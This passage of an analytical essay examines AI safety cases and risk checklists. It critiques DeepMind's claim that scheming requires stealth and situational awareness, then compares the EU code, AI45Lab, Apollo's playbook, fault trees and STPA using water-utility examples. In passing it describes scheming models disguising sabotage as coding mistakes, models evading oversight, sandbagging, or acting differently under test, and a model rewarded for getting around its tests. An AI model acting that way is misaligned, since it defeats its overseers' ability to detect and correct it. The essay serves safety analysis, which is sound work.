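The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had occurred under ordinary oversight without any stealth, and emphasised two cases:

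- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Whether these are counterexamples depends partly on what "severe" means. The safety case doesn't define it, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's update meets this threshold, but Knight Capital's loss falls well short. Shah and colleagues count harm as severe only if it significantly damages humanity, so even CrowdStrike's update might not qualify.

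Both cases were also accidents, so they don't directly show that a scheming AI could do the same without stealth. But they weaken DeepMind's comparison with employees. If a faulty change can get past the usual checks when nobody is hiding anything, a scheming model might only have to make its sabotage look like an ordinary mistake, which probably doesn't take the skill of the best human saboteurs.

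The premise about situational awareness is no better supported. DeepMind described its evidence as expert consensus and cited two works. Cotra's 2022 report describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers accepted this as support for the claim that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but the report doesn't establish how much. The other work, a paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting a flaw in how people score its work or carrying a wrong goal from training into a new setting.

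A model's surroundings can also make up for an ability it lacks. Its instructions may include details of where it is running, and an engineer may give it passwords it couldn't have found. The reviewers imagined an engineer who lets a coding agent work close to Google's live systems. The agent changes how traffic is routed, the automatic checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the risk. An ordinary variation in demand then sets off a chain of failures that cuts off cloud services to payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs only the ability to write and modify code, so this could happen even if DeepMind's tests were perfectly accurate.

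The safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is not limited to scheming. DeepMind could fairly object that this isn't scheming, since most of the text concerns severe harm "via scheming". The reviewers thought the broad wording was deliberate and that DeepMind was assuming oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the conclusion depends heavily on the quality of the oversight, which the safety case describes only in general terms. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments about the other routes to harm. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

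### Reusing the argument somewhere else

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and a different team of colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp's robots work alongside people in places such as car factories, and the company wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

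The team mapped the argument as a tree of numbered claims, with the evidence and defeaters for each. One claim is that a misaligned AI needs at least basic situational awareness to cause unacceptable harm. They recorded the defeater that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. They give no example there, but elsewhere they suggest that an agent could try one configuration after another without understanding any of them. They also asked whether the assumption that all harm from scheming requires both abilities was close enough to the truth to be a useful simplification. They decided that it wasn't, because it ignores harm that doesn't depend on stealth.

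RobotCorp also has a much lower threshold for harm. It can't accept a loss above $10 million, a single death, or more than one casualty, whereas the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm was $1 billion. Lowering the threshold adds many harms, any of which could be a counterexample. Bringing down a national power grid may well take careful concealment, but a robot arm can crush a worker because of one bad line of code. A necessity claim that holds for harms above $10 million also holds for those above $1 billion, but a claim that has only been shown to hold above $1 billion may fail at the lower threshold.

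The change of setting also matters, because a company that buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's "inability" case was really a control case, meaning an argument that safeguards would stop the model.

The team therefore relied mostly on new safeguards, including physical limits on the robots that the agent's code couldn't override. These limits would help whether the bad code came from scheming or from a mistake. The team also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work. RobotCorp is imaginary, so nobody has tested these safeguards. The exercise is good evidence that DeepMind's argument doesn't transfer easily, but not that the replacement would work.

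### How to test a claim of necessity

The same questions can be put to any claim that harm has a precondition:

1. Write the claim as "harm of kind K requires X". Define K by the size of the harm, its cause and the setting, and specify how much of X is required.
2. Look for one harm of kind K without X. Past accidents are a good place to start. Then ask whether a person, another AI system or the surroundings could supply whatever the system lacks.
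3. Check whether the conclusion is still about K. If the premises are about K but the conclusion is about all harm, the argument has a gap.

A plausible imagined case can be enough at the second step, because whoever writes a safety case is responsible for ruling such cases out. It shows that the argument hasn't established that the system is safe, though it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. How much that gap matters depends on how likely the imagined case is.

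The table applies the first two steps to four versions of DeepMind's claim.

| Harm of kind K | X | Possible counterexample | Does K require X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any severe harm | Top human-level stealth | CrowdStrike's faulty update | No, if a $2 billion loss is severe |
| Severe harm from a misaligned model | Basic situational awareness | A model openly pursues a wrong goal, using passwords an engineer gave it | Doubtful |
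| Severe harm through scheming | Top human-level stealth | A model disguises sabotage as an ordinary coding mistake | Doubtful |
| Severe harm through scheming | Some situational awareness | None that comes easily to mind | Probably, almost by definition |

The last claim is the easiest to defend because a system can hardly hide its aims from its overseers without some idea that it has overseers. But it is also the least reassuring, since a model that has no such idea may still cause severe harm in other ways. Narrowing K generally makes the premise easier to defend and the conclusion less useful. Defending the premise for a narrow K does not justify a conclusion about all harm.

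### Limiting a list to deliberate adversaries

An author can avoid drawing too broad a conclusion by stating the list's limit openly, without adding anything to the list. It makes sense to treat deliberate adversaries separately because, unlike accidents, they adapt to safeguards.

Suppose the water company's network has ten weak points. If a random fault is equally likely to occur at any of them, repairing nine removes 90% of the risk from faults, even if the faults have nothing in common. A determined attacker will look for the tenth, so the same repairs may do little to stop him. The company needs to block something he would need whichever weak point he chose, such as a working login. A list of necessary conditions is meant to identify such requirements.

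The two kinds of risk also call for different evidence. If nothing else changes, the number of faults last year is a reasonable guide to the number this year, but the number of attacks is a worse guide because an attacker who failed last year may have learned from it. Combining the two on one list could lead the company to treat attacks as random, or to spend money looking for an attacker whenever a valve breaks.

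Security agencies already use lists of this kind. According to Barrett and colleagues, Britain's National Protective Security Authority treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of malign behaviour by insiders. The list covers only malign behaviour, so an employee's honest mistake is not a counterexample. Carlsmith's conditions are similarly limited to AI systems that seek power. If Shah and colleagues are right that mistakes are rarely severe, a developer concerned only with the worst outcomes has a further reason to start with adversaries.

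Adversaries adapt to safeguards, but some accidental causes of harm do too. Training can teach a model to get around a safeguard without anyone intending it, as when OpenAI rewarded a model for getting around its tests. Staff also adapt, by checking less carefully once a system seems reliable. A safeguard against either problem has to keep working as the model or the staff adapt, even though nobody is attacking it. Most broken sensors and misread labels don't adapt, and a checklist built for attackers can reasonably leave them for someone else to handle.

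To be honest about that limit, the author must state it in the conclusion as well as the introduction. "This model cannot cause severe harm" should become "this model cannot cause losses above $1 billion by scheming, under the following oversight". The author should also say when the claim expires, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that a case like DeepMind's assumes are missing. Planning, for instance, makes a model more useful as well as better at hiding.

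The author must also say who is responsible for assessing everything left out, and whether they have done so. The reviewers found that DeepMind's safety framework assessed misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research, but not mistakes, structural risks or combinations such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. No other document covered these risks.

Barrett and colleagues show how to make such gaps visible. They set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that RobotCorp's coding agent causes unacceptable harm over three months, then divided it:

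| Source of harm | Share of the limit | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |

A harm with several causes goes in the row for its main cause, though the team hadn't yet tested this rule on mixed cases. They also hadn't written the other two safety cases, which were outside the project, so those shares are targets rather than findings. Suppose RobotCorp met its targets for malice and scheming, but the chance of unacceptable harm from mistakes turned out to be 1 in 1,000. The total chance would be about 1 in 930, more than ten times what the company allows, even if the argument about scheming were entirely correct.

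## Rewriting the conditions to cover harm without intent

Barrett and colleagues left mistakes to another safety case. An author who wants one list to cover every kind of harm has to change the conditions instead, usually by replacing intent with a property that a faulty machine or a badly designed market can also have.

Three familiar cases can test each rewrite:

- **Accident:** an AI maintenance system misreads a sensor and stops the town's pumps.
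- **Multi-agent failure:** trading programs react to one another and send a market into a crash, as in May 2010.
- **Structural risk:** five competing firms each skip a safety test, because skipping pays whatever the others do.

Several of the published schemes cover only the most advanced AI or only very large harms. To test them fairly, we assume that each case involves the kind of AI they cover and does enough damage to qualify.

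### Replacing intent with propensity

Propensity is how likely a system is to behave in a given way, whether or not it can be said to intend anything. If propensity replaces intent, the list becomes capability, access, propensity and opportunity.

The original list couldn't account for the 0.002 chance that the maintenance system stops the pumps within a year. The new one can. Suppose the system takes 10,000 sensor readings a year and gets one in 100,000 seriously wrong. It has permission to stop the pumps, and the staff notice 98% of its errors in time to override it. The expected number of wrongful shutdowns in a year is

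> 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 = 0.002

which, for a number this small, is practically the same as the chance of at least one. The utility can halve the risk by halving the error rate or by halving the share of errors that the staff miss.

A person may have no intent to harm anyone, but hardly any system has an error rate of exactly zero, so a safety team can reduce propensity but usually can't remove it. The list therefore becomes a set of factors to reduce, and no longer includes a condition that somebody can block once and forget about. This is less convenient, but it describes more accurately how people prevent accidents.

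Testers can also measure propensity without first settling whether a model can intend anything, by counting how often the model tries to get around its overseers. The count covers models that scheme, models that have picked up a bad habit and models that are confused. It doesn't distinguish between them, so testers still have to investigate the cause before choosing a remedy.

But propensity describes only the AI system, not the people using it. The former contractor's coding model may have no tendency to attack waterworks until he asks it to. Testers can measure how often the model complies with requests like his, but not how many people will make them. The police can reduce the number of people who make such requests through deterrence, so a list that replaced intent with propensity throughout would leave out that safeguard. It is better to use propensity for AI systems and keep intent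 for people.

### The European Union's three groups

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI ("GPAI") does roughly this. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced models. An appendix sets out sources of "systemic risk" in three groups, shortened here:

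| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Hacking; weapons; serious infringement of rights; manipulation; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-range planning; reasoning about itself; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling several media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; "hallucinating" or misinforming; discriminatory bias; "lack of performance reliability"; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; "colluding" with other AI; "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI |
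| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools and physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable guardrails; theft or leaks of the model; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the surroundings; lack of explainability; "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems"; inappropriate use |

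Human intent survives in the third group, where the entry on attackers and defenders includes the number and motivation of malicious actors.

The pump accident fits easily because it involves unreliable performance, access to a physical system and too little human oversight. The voice software that flagged 97% of English tests would also fit as a case of inappropriate use, which the appendix illustrates with applications that don't match a model's abilities.

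The appendix also covers the market crash, mainly through its entry for "interactions." The fund's selling program had no particular tendency to collude or mis-coordinate. It sold a fixed share of the trading volume, as its owner wanted. "Interactions" fits the crash better than those tendencies do because it doesn't describe a trait of any one program.

None of the 37 entries covers the five firms' reason for skipping the test. Elsewhere the appendix gives concentration of power and threats to economic security as examples of risks to consider, so a developer might well notice the damage competition does. But each developer assesses the risks from its own model, and nothing directs it to ask what its rivals gain by being careless.

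The code calls these sources "non-exhaustive" and defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk alone or with others, so it doesn't treat any one of them as necessary for harm. A developer therefore can't prove safety by ruling out one entry, and a single counterexample can't refute the list. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, considering several sources of risk already goes beyond what companies were doing.

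Capability is the one necessary condition that remains. The AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The voice software had no such capabilities. This condition is a reasonable way to limit a law to a few large developers, but a hospital that borrows the three groups for its own checklist should leave it out, since many of the hospital's accidents will come from software that isn't very good.

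### Giving accidents a threat source

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, chose broader terms. Their framework examines each danger under three headings: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability (E-T-C for short). AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's own page, names a threat source for each of four kinds of risk:

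| Kind of risk | Threat source |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious outsiders |
| Loss of control | The model's propensity to undermine control |
| Accident | "Human operational error or model misjudgment" |
| Systemic | "Tech–institutional misalignment" |

The last entry means a mismatch between AI and existing social, economic and institutional arrangements, not misalignment in the usual sense.

Under this scheme, the pump accident has an environment (the waterworks), a threat source (the model's misjudgment) and an enabling capability (the power to control pumps). Unlike the original list, the scheme also has a place for lack of skill. It puts the lack of skill that makes the system go wrong under threat source, separate from the skill that lets it do damage, which goes under capability.

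The five firms and the market crash would both have to be classified as systemic risk. Exchanges and safety rules that can't cope with fast, widely used AI are the kind of mismatch the framework describes. But an analyst who writes "tech–institutional misalignment" in the middle column still doesn't know which institution to change, or how.

As a condition, "threat source" is almost as uninformative as "intent" would be if it meant only that harm occurred. Every harm has a source, so the condition is always met, and nobody can prevent harm by eliminating every threat source. The heading is still useful because the analyst has to name the source, which affects the choice of safeguard. An identity check can address a malicious outsider, for example, but an operator's slip requires a better control panel.

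Shanghai AI Laboratory's published tests are narrower than its framework. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory evaluated 18 models on seven dangers and placed the results in green, yellow or red zones. The dangers covered misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, but not accidents. The only systemic danger was collusion, which the laboratory tested by having AI agents work together to defraud people. This is a multi-agent risk, but the fraud is deliberate, so the test wouldn't reveal a loop like the one in the market crash. The laboratory didn't assign collusion a zone, because the relation between a model's capability and its risk isn't enough to assess it. Liu, Yu and colleagues published an updated assessment under the same title in February 2026. AI45Lab's current list still has seven subjects and doesn't include operators' errors or unintended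 interactions.

### Working only on the surroundings

Another option is to drop intent and put nothing about the system's character in its place. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, do this in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, which is for policymakers. They set aside capabilities and propensities because researchers don't yet understand well enough how either contributes to loss of control. They work on three things that people can change from outside:

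- **deployment context:** what people use the system for, and the environment in which they use it;
- **affordances:** the resources and opportunities in its environment through which the system can affect the world;
- **permissions:** what the system has authorisation to do with them.

(Many writers, including those behind the EU's code, use "affordance" more loosely and would include the permissions.)

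They suggest questions for each one. Is the setting high-stakes, such as a power grid or a military command? Could a failure spread to connected systems? Does the task need this affordance, and what else could the system do with it? Does the system have only the permissions it needs for the job?

These questions work well on the pumps. A water supply is critical infrastructure, so the utility would look closely at the maintenance system's affordances. It might decide that the system needs to read the sensors and raise an alarm, but not to stop the pumps without a person's approval. This limit would prevent the accident whether the cause is a misreading, a bug or a hidden aim. The drawback is a slower response when a pump does need to stop, and Stix and colleagues accept that the utility has to weigh this against the benefit.

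Whether failures could cascade, the second question about context, is the right question to ask about the market crash, but it is harder to answer there because the fund could see only its own program and the fast traders could see only theirs. A narrower permission could still have helped. The fund could have forbidden its program to sell below a certain price without needing to see the whole market.

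The broader argument of the *Playbook* also leaves out intent. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control. They call this state a necessary precondition for loss of control, which then needs only a catalyst. The catalyst may be misalignment or a "pure malfunction" unrelated to the system's goals, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent loss of control. Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a catalyst forever. They give no probabilities, but if, for example, a vulnerable society had a 1% chance of a serious catalyst each year, it would have about a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years and a 63% chance in a century.

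Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push society into this state, as companies and governments give AI wider permissions in more important settings. The five firms face the same sort of pressure. The *Playbook* forecasts this pressure but does not include it among the three things to check. A firm could fill in all three headings correctly, see that its permissions were too wide, and keep them because its rivals' were just as wide. Stix and colleagues also exclude gradual human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain.

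### Different conditions for different routes

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, doubt that one set of conditions can fit every route to catastrophe. For AI acting more or less independently, they examine five variables:

- capability, which depends on the task and the setting;
- autonomy, the extent to which the system can choose and carry out actions with little human intervention;
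- access, meaning any channel through which it can have external effects, including a person who acts on its advice;
- persistence, the duration and continuity of the process;
- strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond, and to adapt.

They say that these are "not a checklist" that every catastrophe must satisfy. For example, a system with little autonomy can help a malicious user, and a single action can do great damage without any persistence. To describe misaligned AI acting independently, they add two more variables: how far its behaviour diverges from the intended objectives or constraints, and how weak the safeguards are. Divergence plays much the same role as propensity does in the EU's code.

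The pump example shows why analysts shouldn't treat the five variables as necessary. Suppose an analyst scores the maintenance system from 0 to 1 on each variable and multiplies the results, giving it 0.5 for capability, 0.9 for autonomy, 0.9 for access, 0.8 for persistence and 0 for strategic competence. The product is 0, even though the system can still misread a sensor. Sienicki and Sienicki reject this kind of multiplication. They also propose no scales or weights, so an analyst can use their variables to decide what to look at but not to measure how dangerous a system is.

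The variables describe one system at a time, so they don't explain the market crash, although Sienicki and Sienicki note that many services built on one model may share its weaknesses. They treat competition between developers as a separate route, which depends more on incentives and deployment decisions. A structural risk therefore calls for other conditions, which someone still has to list. Listing them separately is more honest than forcing the five firms into a list about autonomous machines.

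| Conditions | Accident at the pumps | Market crash | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, access, intent, opportunity | No | No | No |
| The same, with propensity in place of intent | Yes, as an error rate | No, if testers examine each program alone | No |
| EU code: capabilities, propensities, affordances and other sources | Yes | Yes, under "interactions" | Only some of the possible damage, not the incentive |
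| Environment, threat source, capability | Yes | In name, as systemic risk | In name, as systemic risk |
| Deployment context, affordances, permissions | Yes | Partly, through cascading failures and limits on each program | The pressure is in the argument but not in the conditions |
| Capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence | Partly, with divergence and weak safeguards added | No | No, left to a separate route |

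Every rewrite handles accidents better than the original does, but the rewrites are much less successful with the other two cases because propensity, permission and autonomy each describe a single system. The crash came from how several programs responded to one another, and the five firms' problem would remain even if each firm replaced its AI with a better model.

### Conditions for interactions and incentives

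The remedy is to add conditions that describe the relations between systems or firms. For a spiral like the market crash or the $23.7 million textbook, there are three:

1. Each system's output changes what another system does.
2. The responses magnify a disturbance instead of damping it.
3. Nothing stops the process in time, such as a maximum price, a pause in trading or a person watching.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents a damaging spiral, so this is a true precondition checklist, and none of its conditions requires intent. But it covers only harm that involves magnification. Two controllers that each open a valve and together burst a pipe cause harm without magnifying anything. In that case, the relevant condition is that the two actions are safe separately but dangerous together.

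Three different conditions apply to the five firms: each gains more by leaving out a precaution than it loses by doing so, other people bear most of the harm, and no rule or penalty offsets the firm's net gain. In the earlier game, a fine of more than 2 would remove the last condition. To judge whether persuading one firm to drop out would help, a regulator also needs to know whether a rival would replace it. That isn't a fourth condition, because the remaining firms do harm either way.

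Multiplying all the probabilities together would give the wrong answer, because the contractor's attack, the misread sensor and a harmful interaction could each cut off the water on their own. If their yearly chances are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, the chance that at least one happens is at most their sum, 0.006. Multiplying them gives six in a billion, which is the chance of all three happening in the same year if they are independent. The finished checklist is therefore several short lists joined by "or", which engineers draw as a fault tree.

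Filling in the rewritten checklist takes more than one organization. A developer can fill in the rows on its model's propensities, and the utility can list the permissions. Neither can usually see how other companies' systems will react, or what a rival earns by cutting corners, so an exchange, an industry body or a regulator has to supply those rows. If nobody does, the developer should mark them as unassessed, because readers can easily mistake a blank row for a low risk.

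### What evidence each condition needs

Some of these conditions are far easier to measure than others.

| Condition | Evidence it calls for | How well people can measure it now |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Many trials in realistic settings; incident reports | Well for common errors with a clear right answer; poorly for rare errors and for models that recognise a test |
| Affordances and permissions | A list of tools, logins and authorisations, and attempts to get past them | Well for access that people granted; less well for access a system could find |
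| Deployment context | A map of who and what depends on the system | Fairly well, apart from forgotten dependencies |
| Autonomy and persistence | Logs of how long a system acts without approval | Easy to count, but with no agreed scale of danger |
| Strategic competence | Trials against people or systems that respond | Poorly, because results may not carry over to other opponents |
| Interaction | Trials with all the systems running together | Poorly, unless one organisation runs them all |
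| Incentives | What a precaution costs, and who bears the harm without it | Roughly, with no agreed threshold |

Showing that an error is rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the maintenance system seriously misreads fewer than one reading in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 readings in a row without such an error. That takes three and a half days at one second per reading, but the same number of hour-long tasks would take an AI agent 34 years of running time. Many copies of the agent can share the work, but somebody still has to check the results.

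The tests must also resemble real use. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers to give a model the tools it is likely to have in practice, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. These rules are sensible, but they don't stop a model from behaving better when it detects a test, and they don't specifically call for trials alongside other companies' systems.

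Incident reports could fill part of the gap. Signatories must report serious incidents involving their models to the EU's AI Office, and their reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death. Because the reports also cover relevant patterns of near misses, they could eventually show how often a model goes wrong in real use, which laboratory tests can only estimate. Good reports would also record what engineers knew beforehand.

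Permissions are easier to check because somebody had to grant them. But OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly by using logins that other people had left exposed, which no inventory of OpenAI's own permissions would have included. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future system might persuade a badly informed user to grant it more permissions. An inventory therefore shows only the minimum a system can do, and testers have to try to get past the listed permissions to learn what else is possible.

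Interactions are hard to test partly because there are so many. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Testing each pair might be feasible, but Lee's simulated markets suggest that mixtures of models can behave quite differently from markets where every firm uses the same one. Looking for the third condition, the missing limit, takes less work. A price cap works against almost any spiral, including those no tester thought of.

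*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems that lack scientific or technical consensus from those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it properly. Measuring rare propensities and interactions is mostly the first kind of problem. A utility can start trimming permissions without waiting for better science, because that is mostly the second kind. Incentives involve both kinds. A regulator can ask five firms what a safety test costs them and how many customers they would lose if it delayed a product, but the firms have a reason to exaggerate both figures.

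## Working back from the harm

A precondition checklist starts with an actor and lists what that actor would need to cause harm. Safety engineers often start with the harm and look for every way it could happen. This takes longer, but they don't have to decide beforehand whether anyone intends the harm.

### The checklist as one branch of a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways an unwanted event can come about. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain the method in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, works backwards to its immediate causes and then to their causes, and stops at events simple enough to count or prevent. A gate connects each event to its causes. An AND gate means the event happens only if all the causes do, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

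Suppose a regional water company uses AI to run its pumps and forecast demand, and the event at the top is a town running out of water for an hour or more. A small tree might look like this:

> town runs dry = misuse OR accident OR structural cause
>
> misuse = capability AND access AND intent AND opportunity
>
> accident = the AI controller makes a serious error AND the monitoring system misses it
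>
> structural cause = every bidder for the region's water contract keeps small reserves to hold its price down AND a heatwave pushes demand above supply

In the structural branch, the forecasts are accurate and nobody breaks a rule. A company that kept larger reserves would lose the contract to a cheaper competitor.

The precondition checklist is the second line, an AND gate under an OR gate. Blocking any of the four conditions prevents misuse, but the town can still run out of water through either of the other branches.

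Engineers define a minimal cut set as a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the event at the top of the tree, but would not be enough if any of them were removed. This tree has three, one with four members and two with two members each. A condition is necessary for the harm only if it belongs to every minimal cut set. Intent belongs to only one, and no condition belongs to all three, so the company can't prevent the harm by blocking just one condition.

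The company can change that by building each town a tank that holds several hours' supply. A town then runs dry only if something cuts the supply and its tank also fails or empties, so every cut set gains a new condition.

### Adding up the branches

Suppose the town's chance of running dry in a given year is 2% from misuse, 3% from accident and 1% from structural causes, and that the three are independent. The chance that none of them happens that year is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 94.1%, so the chance that the town runs dry from at least one of these causes is about 5.9%.

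| Change | Calculation | Chance that the town runs dry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 | 5.9% |
| Halve misuse | 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 | 4.9% |
| Remove misuse entirely | 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 | 4.0% |
| Halve accidents | 1 − 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.99 | 4.4% |
| Halve structural causes | 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.995 | 5.4% |

Even a checklist that worked perfectly would leave about two-thirds of the risk. In the table for the contractor's attack, halving any of the four conditions had the same effect because they were under an AND gate. Here the branches are under an OR gate, so halving the largest one helps most, and this company should look at accidents first unless they are much more expensive to prevent. If the tanks prevented half of all shortages, whatever the cause, they would reduce the total to 2.9%, which is better than eliminating misuse.

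### When the branches share a cause

The calculation assumes that the branches are independent, but real branches often aren't. A shared cause matters most under an AND gate, where the analyst is relying on a backup.

The 3% for accidents could come from a 30% chance that the controller makes a serious error during the year and a 10% chance that the monitoring system misses it. If the monitor is another copy of the controller's model, it may misread the same sensor in the same way. If it therefore misses 60% of the errors, the accident branch rises from 3% to 18%, and the total from 5.9% to 20%. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of identical valves that can all fail at once because of one manufacturing defect. A simple pressure switch might be a less sophisticated monitor than a second AI, but it would be unlikely to share the controller's mistakes.

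Under an OR gate, a shared cause may barely change the total risk but still change which safeguard is best. Suppose the company cuts costs in one year out of four to keep its contract. In those years it has fewer guards, fewer engineers and smaller reserves, so the risk rises on all three branches together.

| | Misuse | Accident | Structural cause | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of cost-cutting | 5% | 9% | 4% | 17.0% |
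| Any other year | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 2% | 3% | 1% | 5.7% |

The averages for the branches are the same as before, and the total is only slightly lower. But ending the cost-cutting would reduce the risk to 2.0%, whereas eliminating misuse would reduce it only to 3.9%. An analyst who estimated each branch separately could get all three figures right without noticing the cost-cutting. This is a practical reason to consider structure in every branch as well as giving it a branch of its own.

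### Harm without a failed part

A fault tree generally breaks a harm down into faults, but harm can also occur when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars wouldn't start. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferries had moved the cars with their engines off.

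Leveson and Thomas argue that traditional methods depend on taking a system apart, which is safe only if the parts work independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and are not subject to feedback loops. The two booksellers' pricing programs met none of these conditions. Leveson and Thomas's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst asks who or what is supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and how that control could be inadequate.

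The method has four steps. The AI controller that sets water pressure on a hill with a dialysis clinic is a small enough deployment to illustrate all of them.

The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable. Here they include a patient's death and a burst main. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. "Pressure on the hill is too low to supply the clinic" is a hazard, while "the sensor breaks" is only a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes this early, because an analyst who writes down a broken sensor may stop looking for other explanations. Next, the analyst reverses the hazard to get a constraint: the pressure must stay high enough to supply the clinic. A further constraint is that if the pressure does fall too low,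 staff must find out and restore the supply before patients come to harm.

Everyone agrees that an aircraft shouldn't crash, but the list of losses for an AI system can be controversial. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that people often disagree about which outcomes of AI are acceptable, and that the answer can depend on the setting. A water company that consulted only its own managers might list a high electricity bill as a loss but leave out harm to the clinic.

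Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a map of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The manager sets targets for the controller and decides how many operators work at night. The controller operates the pumps and valves, and the night operator can override it. Information returns through a pressure sensor, the operator's alarms and the manager's monthly electricity bill. The map already shows a problem, because none of this information indicates whether the clinic has water.

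The third step is to find unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four questions for each instruction: could it be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long?

| Instruction | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
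| Controller lowers the pressure | A weak pipe bursts | The clinic loses water during treatment | The pressure drops before a backup pump has started | The pressure stays low after the clinic opens |
| Operator takes over | Nobody corrects the low pressure | The operator interrupts a correct response to a burst main | The operator acts after the clinic has run dry | The operator hands back control before anyone has fixed the fault |

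The last step is to work out scenarios that explain why someone or something would act in these ways. Many involve the process model, which is a controller's picture of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a touchdown signal, so the computer registered the craft as on the ground and switched off its engines while it was still 40 metres up. According to the handbook, the vibration was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements.

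The water controller could go wrong in a similar way. Its only sensor is at the bottom of the hill, where the pressure is fine. The operator sees normal readings and leaves the controller alone. The manager sees a smaller bill and concludes that the system is working well. Each response is sensible given the information available, but the clinic runs out of water. The analyst must also consider cases where the right instruction doesn't take effect, such as when an operator sends a command to a jammed valve. These scenarios suggest adding a second sensor at the clinic, an alarm that goes straight to the operator, and a minimum pressure setting that the controller can't change.

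The analyst does not need to establish intent, because a saboteur who tampers with a sensor and an engineer who puts it in the wrong place can cause the same unsafe action. Slides hosted by INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, explicitly include both intentional and inadvertent losses. Intent still matters when choosing the remedy, because a saboteur may also tamper with a second sensor.

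### What STPA has found in AI companies

The most informative application to advanced AI so far is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), in which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined an AI agent that writes code inside a typical AI company. They used public documents to reconstruct how such a company controls its agents, then applied STPA and two related methods.

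They used one of these, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, to search the companies' published safety frameworks for gaps in control. The frameworks named no person or team responsible for four important tasks, including authorizing a pause or restriction on a system. They named someone who could expand an agent's use before an audit, but no one who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these tasks privately, so the finding covers only what outsiders can check.

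STPA drew attention to delay. Staff may be right to stop an agent but stop it too late because an alert sat in a queue or approval was slow. Neither testing the model nor testing whether the stop command works would reveal this.

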